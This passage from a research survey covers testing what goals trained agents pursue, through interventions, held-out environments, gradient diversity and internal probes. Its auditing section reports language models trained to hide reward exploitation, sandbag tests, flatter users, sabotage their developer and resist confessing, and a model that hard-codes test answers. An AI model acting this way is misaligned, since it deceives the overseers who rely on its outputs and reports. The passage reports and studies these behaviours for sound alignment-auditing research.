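Another experiment by Déletang and colleagues shows how an intervention changes the probabilities of two rival explanations. In the "mimic" environment, a blue agent and a red agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same time. The leader picks a direction at random, and the imitator usually makes the same move. An analyst has to work out which agent is the leader, starting with a probability of 50 percent for each.

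Suppose the imitator matches the leader 89 percent of the time. Whether blue or red leads, both agents step left with probability ½ × 0.89 = 0.445. Every other pair of moves is also equally likely under both hypotheses, so however long the analyst watches, the probability that blue leads stays at 50 percent.

Now the analyst forces red to step left. If blue is the leader, it still steps left half the time, because it isn't responding to red. If blue is the imitator, it steps left 89 percent of the time. Bayes' rule then gives

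P(blue leads | do(red left), blue left) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.89) ≈ 0.36

P(blue leads | do(red left), blue right) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.11) ≈ 0.82

The reported values are 0.361 and 0.823. The paper describes an imitator that acts randomly 10 percent of the time, which would suggest a match rate of 95 percent, but the results fit a rate of about 89 percent.

A blue step to the right is the stronger evidence, because an imitator would rarely make it. One forced move isn't enough to tell whether blue leads or imitates, but ten usually are. The probability that blue leads falls to about 2.5 percent if blue matches red in nine of ten forced moves, and rises to about 99 percent if it matches in only five.

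The same reasoning applies to "seeks the coin" and "goes right", whose predictions differ once someone moves the coin. Bellot and colleagues point to a general theorem behind this. It implies that data collected without interventions can't, in general, establish how an agent would behave under an intervention.

Sometimes an analyst has a recording of an agent but cannot rerun the agent. In another experiment, Déletang and colleagues used two identical rooms, each with a red pill and a green pill, and opened the gate to one at random. From a single recording of an unknown agent taking a red pill, they estimated a 99.2 percent chance that it would have taken red in the other room too. They assumed that the agent resembled one of two agents they had trained, one to collect red pills and one to collect green. An agent that prefers red in one room and green in the other would break this assumption.

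### A hidden cue in Pong

An agent's reliance on a misleading cue can go unnoticed even in a familiar environment. In the video game Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the computer's paddle follows the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a correlation above 99 percent between the heights of the computer's paddle and the ball. When they made that paddle invisible, agents that had played well fell to the level of random play, although the ball was still visible. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect an agent's decisions, did not reveal this reliance because they had marked the ball as well as both paddles.

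Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made a smaller change. In Pong, they kept the computer's paddle visible but froze it whenever the ball was moving toward the agent. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21. With two standard training algorithms, the agents' scores fell sharply, from 18 to −15 for PPO and from 19 to −15 for DQN. Agents trained with IMPALA and a different network fell only from 9 to 6.

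The altered game was not harder. Blüml and colleagues had more than 120 people each practice one of 15 Atari games and then play an altered version. Their scores rose in 13 of the games, including Pong.

These results show what information the agents used, but not necessarily what they were pursuing. An agent might be trying to return the ball, using the other paddle to predict where the ball will go, or it might be trying to keep its own paddle level with the other one. Both explanations predict failure when the other paddle freezes, so this probe doesn't distinguish between them.

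### Habits that depend on the agent's own path

In the T-maze and in Pong, the misleading coincidence was part of the environment. An agent can also create one by always behaving the same way. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. In its example, an office robot normally fetches coffee through a corridor and visits the printer room only to make copies. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot takes the longer route to the coffee machine through the printer room and comes back with copies instead of coffee.

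In the main experiment, an agent sees a green or purple signal only in the first cell of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same color at the far end. It can remember past observations. The correct goal gives a reward of 1, the wrong one gives −1, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Once the agent has learned to take the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, its position indicates which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal without losing reward.

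The formal definition compares watching with intervening. Let Φ(s) be the features of state s that the agent takes into account. Policy π confounds these features if, for some state and action,

R(Φ(s), a | π) ≠ R(do(Φ(s)), a | π)

or if predictions of the next state differ in the same way. The left side is the reward in states that the policy actually reaches. The right side covers every state with those features, including ones the policy never reaches. If the only feature is position, the reward at the green goal is always 1 on the left side, because the agent arrives there only after a green signal. If someone else puts the agent there, the reward could be 1 or −1.

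Suau and colleagues trained agents in the ordinary maze and tested them in a version with a patch of ice that slides the agent from one path to the other. They averaged the results over ten training runs. At first, agents trained with PPO improved in both versions. Once they had settled on their two paths, their scores in the icy version fell because they could no longer choose the correct goal. The researchers also gave the network the same observations with the signal swapped and measured how much its action probabilities changed. The swap affected the probabilities near the goals early in training, but only in the first cell by the end.

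Adding ice puts the agent on paths that were already available in the ordinary maze. The agent could take the upper path after a purple signal there, and probably did while it was still exploring, but once trained it never does. A state can therefore be off-distribution even if the agent could reach it in the training environment.

More varied experience helped. DQN learns from a store of past steps, many of them from earlier versions of the policy. It kept working on the ice with a store of 100,000 steps but got worse with 10,000. Replacing 20 percent of the actions with random ones protected PPO in this maze, but added randomness didn't help in another environment, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door.

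Déletang and colleagues found a similar habit by pushing an agent off its path. The agent had no internal memory, so after seeing a cue it walked along one wall and used the wall as a reminder of which way to turn. It chose the correct arm of the maze at least 97 percent of the time when left alone. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall, it chose correctly 10.7 percent of the time for one cue and 0.4 percent for the other. An agent with internal memory still chose correctly in 99.6 percent of runs.

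### A distance built from interventions

A set of such changes can serve as a diversity measure. Start from a situation that both policies reach in training. Let cᵢ be one of the changes, and let Y be an outcome worth recording, such as the agent's next step or the first object it reaches. With positive weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and TV for total variation distance,

D_I(π₁, π₂) = Σ wᵢ · TV(P₁(Y | do(cᵢ)), P₂(Y | do(cᵢ)))

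The effect of one change on a single policy is

Eᵢ(π) = TV(P(Y | do(cᵢ)), P(Y))

In their swapped-signal test, Suau and colleagues measure an effect of this kind, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of TV. If two policies behave identically before the change, the TV distance between them afterwards is at most Eᵢ(π₁) + Eᵢ(π₂). A change can therefore separate two such policies only if it alters the behavior of at least one.

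Suppose a third policy walks to the nearer end of the corridor and steps right from the middle. In training, it behaves exactly like the coin-seeker and the right-goer. The table shows each policy's next step, starting with the agent in cell 3 and the coin in cell 5.

| Change | Coin-seeker | Right-goer | Nearer-end policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right | Right | Right |
| Push the agent to cell 2 | Right | Right | Left |
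| Move the coin to cell 1 | Left | Right | Right |
| Both | Left | Right | Left |

With equal weights on the three changes, the distance between any two of the policies is 2/3. The push identifies the nearer-end policy within the training environment, since an agent could walk to cell 2 by itself. Telling the coin-seeker apart from the right-goer requires a coin position that never occurs in training.

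Making both changes at once doesn't separate the coin-seeker from the nearer-end policy, because both turn left. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend changing one component at a time, because an experimenter who changes several together can't tell which of them caused a failure.

### Misleading responses

Even a small change to its surroundings can stop a trained agent from performing well. Witty and colleagues trained agents on Amidar, a game where the player earns points by covering the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. When they filled in one to four lines beforehand, or moved the player's starting position, a fully trained agent mostly stood still. Agents trained on these two altered versions earned 77 and 90 percent of the normal reward, so the tasks were clearly possible. The first agent's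 inactivity doesn't show that its goal was to stand still.

Other failures are harder to interpret. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her joey while monkeys attack her. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which earns more points than climbing. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and their coconuts, none of the six kinds of agent they tested scored above 81, though all had scored at least 6,244 before. The low scores could mean that the agents pursued only monkeys and had nothing left to do, or that they couldn't cope with an unfamiliar screen.

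An agent's response to a change can also be partial. Arghal and colleagues had a language model navigate a grid in which it needed a key to open a door. After they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs, so it was rarely lost, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent only with closed doors, and it picked up the key in 99.6 percent of runs when the door was open. "Collect the key" is a reasonable candidate goal for that agent, but for the language model the key looks more like a distraction.

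Two policies can respond differently to a probe even though they share a goal. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) compares two ways of solving a catapult puzzle, one that uses a deflector and one that launches a ball directly. Removing the deflector ruins only the first solution, and shrinking another ball ruins only the second. If Y records success, the distance between the two strategies under these probes is large.

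Some goals lead to different behavior only when several features change at once. Suppose one agent pursues anything yellow or round, and another pursues whatever object is in the maze. Both go to a yellow coin. Changing only the color or only the shape doesn't tell them apart, because both also go to a blue coin and to a yellow cube. Only the second agent goes to a blue cube. With 20 features that could each change in one way, there are 20 single changes, 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in all.

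Trying every combination of features is rarely practical, so researchers have to guess which ones matter. Déletang and colleagues say the main challenge of their method is finding the right hypotheses and experiments. The floor in their T-maze was easy to notice, but they don't expect that to be true in general. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues found the misleading cue because their agents used a readable decision tree. The tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball, so they had reason to try hiding the opponent.

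## Comparing internal mechanisms

Most trained policies are neural networks, which are much harder to read than the decision tree that exposed the misleading cue in Pong. A network uses fixed numbers, called weights, to turn each input into layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and then into action probabilities. The zero-distance proof does not cover comparisons of weights or activations, so an internal measure could in principle separate the coin-seeker from the right-goer using only training levels. To be useful, the measure would also have to ignore internal differences unrelated to goals.

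### Models that respond to different features

A model's input gradient lists how much its output would change if each number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, changed slightly. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train several image classifiers on the same labels and penalize each pair of models by

cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x)) = (∇f₁ · ∇f₂)² / (|∇f₁|² |∇f₂|²)

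where ∇f₁(x) and ∇f₂(x) are the two models' input gradients at a training image x. The penalty is 0 if the gradients are at right angles and 1 if they point in the same or opposite directions. A model that reverses all of another's answers therefore gets the maximum penalty, whereas D-BAT, which trains for disagreement on unlabeled data, could reward it. The formula comes from a definition of independence. If someone adds a little random noise to the image, the mutual information between the two outputs is approximately −½ ln(1 − cos²), which is zero when the gradients are at right angles.

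Two models' input gradients can easily be at right angles when images have thousands of pixels. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, so most small changes to a photograph produce an unnatural image. Teney and colleagues warn that two models can satisfy the loss by responding differently to these unnatural changes while making the same prediction on every natural image.

Suppose two pixels, x₁ and x₂, always have the same brightness in natural images. One model outputs x₁ and another outputs x₂. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the penalty is 0, but the models never disagree on a natural image. To exclude such pairs, Teney and colleagues add a second penalty for each model:

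|proj(∇f(x)) − ∇f(x)|²

Here proj keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along realistic changes, and the method learns which changes are realistic from unlabeled images. In the example, the only realistic change alters both pixels equally. The realistic part of (1, 0) is (½, ½), so the model that outputs x₁ gets a penalty of ½. A model that outputs the average of the two pixels avoids this penalty, but any two models like this have parallel gradients, so no pair that responds to the pixels can avoid both penalties. This is the correct result because natural images allow only one way of using the pixels.

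Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four pictures indicated the correct label. In each of four tests, only one picture still did, and the other three were random. The table gives the accuracy of the best model on each test, averaged over the four. Chance is 50 percent.

| Method | Models trained | Average accuracy |
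|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8 | 62.5% |
| Gradients at right angles | 8 | 63.0% |
| Gradients at right angles | 1,024 | 71.9% |
| Gradients at right angles and realistic | 8 | 76.2% |
| The same, then further training on the parts each model relied on | 8 | 84.8% |
| Training directly on the test conditions | – | 85.5% |

Models trained in the ordinary way learned only the handwritten digit. With the gradient loss alone, each model relied on one or a few pixels, and even a thousand models covered the other pictures poorly. With the constraint to realistic images added, models specialized in recognizable regions.

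However, the two pixels that always match are mathematically like the coin and the wall in CoinRun's training levels. If the realistic images come only from those levels, moving the coin away from the wall counts as an unnatural change, and the method penalizes models that respond to only one of the two. In the collage experiment, the unlabeled images included the test images, which contained every combination of pictures. So this method depends on the inputs it is given as much as training for disagreement does.

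The number of models is also weak evidence of the number of distinct rules. Four models were enough to cover the four pictures, but the method worked well with up to 24, which relied on smaller and smaller parts of the collage. The limit of 24 matched an estimate of how many independent ways the collages could vary.

### Why distance between weights is a poor guide

Comparing weights directly can mislead, even though it seems simpler because it requires no inputs. Two networks can behave identically despite very different weights, or have different goals despite very similar weights.

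A corridor policy could have a single weight w and step left whenever wL is greater than 1, where L is 1 if the coin is to the agent's left and 0 otherwise. With w = 1.1 the policy is the coin-seeker, and with w = 0.9 it is the right-goer, although the weights differ by only 0.2. With w = 50 it behaves exactly as it does with w = 1.1, although those weights differ by 48.9. If the coin is always in cell 5 during training, L is always 0, so w does not affect reward and training does not favor any of the three values.

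The gradient of the score wL − 1 also points in the same direction for all three weights, so the loss from Teney and colleagues would treat the coin-seeker and the right-goer as duplicates.

Larger networks have many more ways to store the same policy. Reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change any output, and a layer with 128 channels allows 128! orders, or more than 10²¹⁵. Two training runs could learn the same computation with the units in a different order, and their weights would be far apart. Matching the corresponding units before measuring the distance between weights would remove this problem, but a small remaining difference could still determine whether the agent turns around for a coin.

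### Cheese-tracking channels in a maze network

Researchers can search each network for a representation of a particular goal instead of comparing whole networks. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* examines one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, a network with 3.5 million weights. In its training mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 region at the top right.

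When the cheese is elsewhere, this agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner. In about 5,200 sampled mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, it reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. Three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, were enough to predict with 82.4 percent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese seemed to matter even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, although it makes no difference to an optimal agent. The network seems to pursue different goals in different circumstances, so a single goal would describe it badly.

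Each of the 11 channels that track the cheese is a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. To test the channels' function, the researchers replaced these activations with values recorded in a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the action changed in 11 percent. The channels therefore affect behavior mainly through the cheese's location, but also through other information they carry.

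The results were less clear in a stricter check, which averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square, not just the forks. Replacing the cheese channels changed the probabilities by an average of 1.26 percent when the cheese location was random and 0.88 percent when it was the same. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. The paper describes this as somewhat weaker than expected if the channels only tracked the cheese. Most squares probably don't require a choice between cheese and corner, which would lower the average effect.

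The researchers also edited the channels by hand, in mazes without cheese. They raised one activation in one channel, at the position corresponding to a target square, and measured how readily the agent went there. Their score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct actions along the shortest path:

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₜ)^(1/t)

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. For a path of ten steps with the same probability at every step, these scores correspond to a 1.3 and a 2.6 percent chance, respectively, of walking straight to the target. The edits partly redirect the agent, and squares far from its usual route to the corner are harder to target.

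Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The cheese must therefore also influence the agent through parts of the network that the researchers had not identified. Finding these 11 channels inactive would not prove that a network lacked a cheese goal.

It is also unclear whether the channels represent a goal or only a fact about the maze. The researchers recorded how the activations at this layer changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted that difference while the agent was moving. In many mazes, the agent then behaved as if the cheese were not there. Adding the difference did not make the agent more likely to seek the cheese. These results fit a representation of the cheese's location better than one of how much the agent wants it. An agent that avoided cheese would also need to represent its location.

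The researchers still had to use unfamiliar mazes to study the channels. They identified the channels by looking at activations with the cheese in different places, and took the replacement values from other mazes. A developer who had only the original training mazes could not have run the same tests over the whole maze.

### Reading a map from a language model

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. Arghal and colleagues used probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, as it navigated text versions of grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. They gave a probe the activations from one layer and the coordinates of a square, and trained it to predict whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.

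A probe with one hidden layer was right about 70 percent of the time, and 75.7 percent on 11 by 11 grids. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, was right 39.1 percent of the time on the same grids. The decoded maps often marked several squares around the goal as the goal, but the best guess for the goal's position was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest grids.

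Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's actions were optimal for its decoded map. On average over the grid sizes, 82.5 percent were. Among actions that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9 percent were optimal for the map. They interpret many of these mistakes as the result of an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This would help tell beliefs from goals, but the evidence is not strong. About 87 percent of the model's actions were optimal for the real grid, so the decoded map predicted its behavior less well than the real grid did.

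The probes' results depended on whether they were taken before or after the model wrote out its reasoning. Map accuracy fell from 75 percent before the reasoning to 60 percent after it, while a decoder's accuracy in predicting the next action rose from 41.5 to 66.5 percent. Before the reasoning, the same decoder predicted all of the next five actions correctly 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guesses, so the model's activations contain some information about a plan.

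Changing this information did not reliably change the model's actions. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with values from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This had no effect when they replaced activations at a single layer, at the text positions where the probes had worked. The actions changed only when they replaced activations at all layers, and only at the positions describing the grid or just before the answer. The probes show that the activations they read contain the goal's location, but not that the model gets the location from those activations when it chooses an action.

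### Auditing for hidden objectives

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective or behavior, and another group tries to discover it. Such games test whether access to a model's internals helps people in practice. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams discovered the objective. In another game from 2025, auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

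Human teams can play each game only once, so researchers have begun to use automated auditors. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent the same hidden-objective challenge, with tools for chatting with the model, analyzing data and examining the model's internals. The agent was able to uncover the objective. In one investigation, internal features suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the model's answers.

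AuditBench allows a more systematic comparison. It contains 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests. Some learned the behavior from example conversations and others from documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained all 56 models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

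With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without access to internals, by having a second model write many varied openings of texts for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or altered activations helped on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, raising success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3 to 4 points. One tool, which altered activations to make a model more honest, reduced success to 22.3 percent overall, because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator pursued false leads.

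Information about the training data can be more useful than seeing the activations. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and none of the internal tools helped reveal this. The tool that worked had the models write the user's side of a conversation. The models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in their training examples. The investigator then compared how the models treated people from different companies, and found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

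These models may be unusually easy to audit, since training on a single narrow behavior can leave clear traces in the activations. Most of the hidden behaviors also appear once someone asks the right question, so they are less hidden than a goal that no available test reveals. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an easier task, with models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the two harmless models.

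### Counting too many goals

Comparing internal mechanisms can make networks with the same goal appear to have different goals. The maze network has 11 channels that track the cheese, so two networks could pursue cheese equally well while relying on different channels. A measure of internal diversity would place them far apart. A search that maximized this measure could fill an archive with networks that all pursue cheese, much as a search for different trajectories could collect 70 routes to one flag.

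A search for different mechanisms can also produce models that differ internally but rely on the same features. Teney and colleagues chose not to train a shared feature-extracting network with their gradient loss, because the network could copy the same feature into several channels. Each classifier could then satisfy the loss by using its own copy of that feature.

Potential shaping causes the same problem for agents that choose actions using an internal model of reward, since two coin-seeking agents could store differently shaped versions of the coin reward and still act alike.

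### Finding information that the policy ignores

The opposite error is to find a representation of something and conclude that the policy pursues it. The right-goer receives the coin's position in its input, and its network may pass this number from layer to layer without using it to choose an action. A probe would then read the coin's position perfectly in both the right-goer and the coin-seeker.

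In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how common this problem is. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule based on one to four of the ten fields in a form. Some models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong fields, and some had no training in explaining themselves. An AI agent saw ten of a model's answers and predicted the rest. The table shows how often its predictions were right.

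| Information given to the agent | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plus sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each field contributed to the answer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into a small number of active features, which people or other models can label. When a model's explanation of itself was truthful, it was more useful than any internal tool. Otherwise, gradient-based methods helped by 3 to 5 points, and the other internal tools made almost no difference.

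Zhong and colleagues then looked at what determined the importance each tool assigned to a field. For relevance patching, whether the rule used the field accounted for about 56 percent of the variation. For the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, it accounted for only about 2 percent, while which field it was accounted for 47 percent. The logit lens mostly reflected the contents of the form, whether or not they affected the answer.

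*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviors that nobody had planted. For example, one language model wrongly described the output of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. After an automated investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. The researchers collected many such edits and asked an AI agent to predict which ones would change a model's behavior. Three tools for reading activations did not improve the predictions, although all three had helped in earlier auditing games.

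The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the feature the edit changed and the behavior in question. But the outputs of the tool that describes activations in ordinary language stated that the feature caused the behavior for only 0.6 percent of the edits that had an effect, so the agent had to guess at the cause from the feature and the behavior appearing together.

### Confirming an internal finding

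These results suggest that before concluding that a representation is part of a policy's goal, a developer should change the representation and check that the policy's behavior changes as predicted. The developer should also change other things while keeping the represented goal the same, and check that behavior mostly stays the same. The maze study did both by comparing cheese in a new place with cheese in the same place. Gradients may have done well in Pando for a similar reason, since a gradient measures how a small change would affect the answer.

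Even this test can mislead, because a forced activation may take a value that never occurs in normal use and trigger a response that the policy would otherwise never show. The maze researchers tried a range of values before settling on 5.5 for their single edit. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because redundant channels can compensate for the changed one. Arghal and colleagues found that replacing one layer had no effect but replacing all of them did.

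Even if every internal finding needs confirmation from behavior, the best argument for examining internals is that there are far too many possible behavioral tests, and an internal finding can suggest which one to run. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with access to their models could simply run the edited prompt instead. In AuditBench, the investigator with ordinary chat noticed one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. When it also had a sparse autoencoder, features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and it found the bias in 8 of 16. Two tools that needed no access to internals did even better on this model, with 15 of 16 each.

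Investigators can miss a behavior even when a model's internals give them a good clue. In one case, a model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder revealed features about the format of programming competitions, but the investigators still asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easier to check a hypothesis than to think of the right one. For the coin-seeker and the right-goer, a feature that tracked the coin would be a good reason to move the coin, but the developer would still have to see where the agent went to learn which goal it had.

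### Two networks that always act alike

Suppose two networks choose the same action on every possible input. One stores a table with the correct step for each of the corridor's 20 inputs. The other predicts where each step would lead and chooses the one that ends closer to the coin. No held-out environment or counterfactual probe can separate them. Zhong and colleagues prove a bound that applies here. An internal measurement W can improve the accuracy of predictions by at most

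√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where Y is the model's answer to a new input X, D is the set of known answers, V is the model's explanation, and I is the information W adds about Y. If D already contains the answer to every input, I is zero, and looking inside can't improve the predictions at all.

Under the behavioral definition, the two networks have the same goal, because any reward function that fits one fits the other. *The syntax and semantics of goals* makes a related argument by comparing a reward function to a sentence, whose form can change while its meaning stays the same. A reward function's meaning is the order in which it ranks policies, so two reward functions that rank all policies the same way express the same goal. On this view, potential shaping changes only the form of a goal, as does moving its representation to another part of a network.

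However, two rewards can have the same best policy and still rank other policies differently. Suppose one planner's reward is 1 for reaching the coin, and another's also subtracts 1 for every step away from it. Both planners always walk straight to the coin. Now suppose two other agents start in cell 3 with the coin in cell 5 and never reach it. One paces between cells 3 and 4, and the other between cells 1 and 2. They tie under the plain coin reward. With the penalty, the agent near the coin ranks higher, because the other takes an extra step away at the start. The planners therefore have different goals if goals are compared by how they rank policies, even though both planners always act the same way.

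Amin and Singh's theorem closes this gap in one case. If the reward depends only on the state, and both agents behave optimally under every possible set of transition rules, their rewards can differ only in scale and by an added constant, so the rankings match too.

Some researchers define a goal by how a network selects its actions, so networks that always act alike can have different goals. By Ngo and colleagues' definition, the planner has an internally represented goal and the table does not. A third network might seek a person's approval and predict, on every input, that fetching the coin will earn that approval. It would act just like the coin-seeking planner, but for a different reason.

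*The syntax and semantics of goals* also supports this side. Representations with the same meaning can differ in how easily they combine with other goals, how well they generalize and how efficiently an agent learns with them. In the paper's example, wanting to eat out less is close in meaning to wanting to cook at home more, but cooking at home may be easier to plan for because picking one dish is simpler than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

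Such differences could matter when someone changes the networks. If the left and right controls were swapped, the table would need 20 new entries, while the planner would need only a corrected prediction of what each control does. If further training taught both the approval-seeking network and the coin-seeking planner that the person now preferred an empty-handed agent, the first could stop fetching coins while the second could keep fetching them.

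A defender of the behavioral definition can answer that these are differences in how the networks learn, and that their goals differ only after the change. The disagreement then depends on whether a policy's goal includes how the policy would respond to new training. A developer who plans to keep training a network has a practical reason to care about the represented goal, but if the network will not change, none of its actions depend on how this question is answered.
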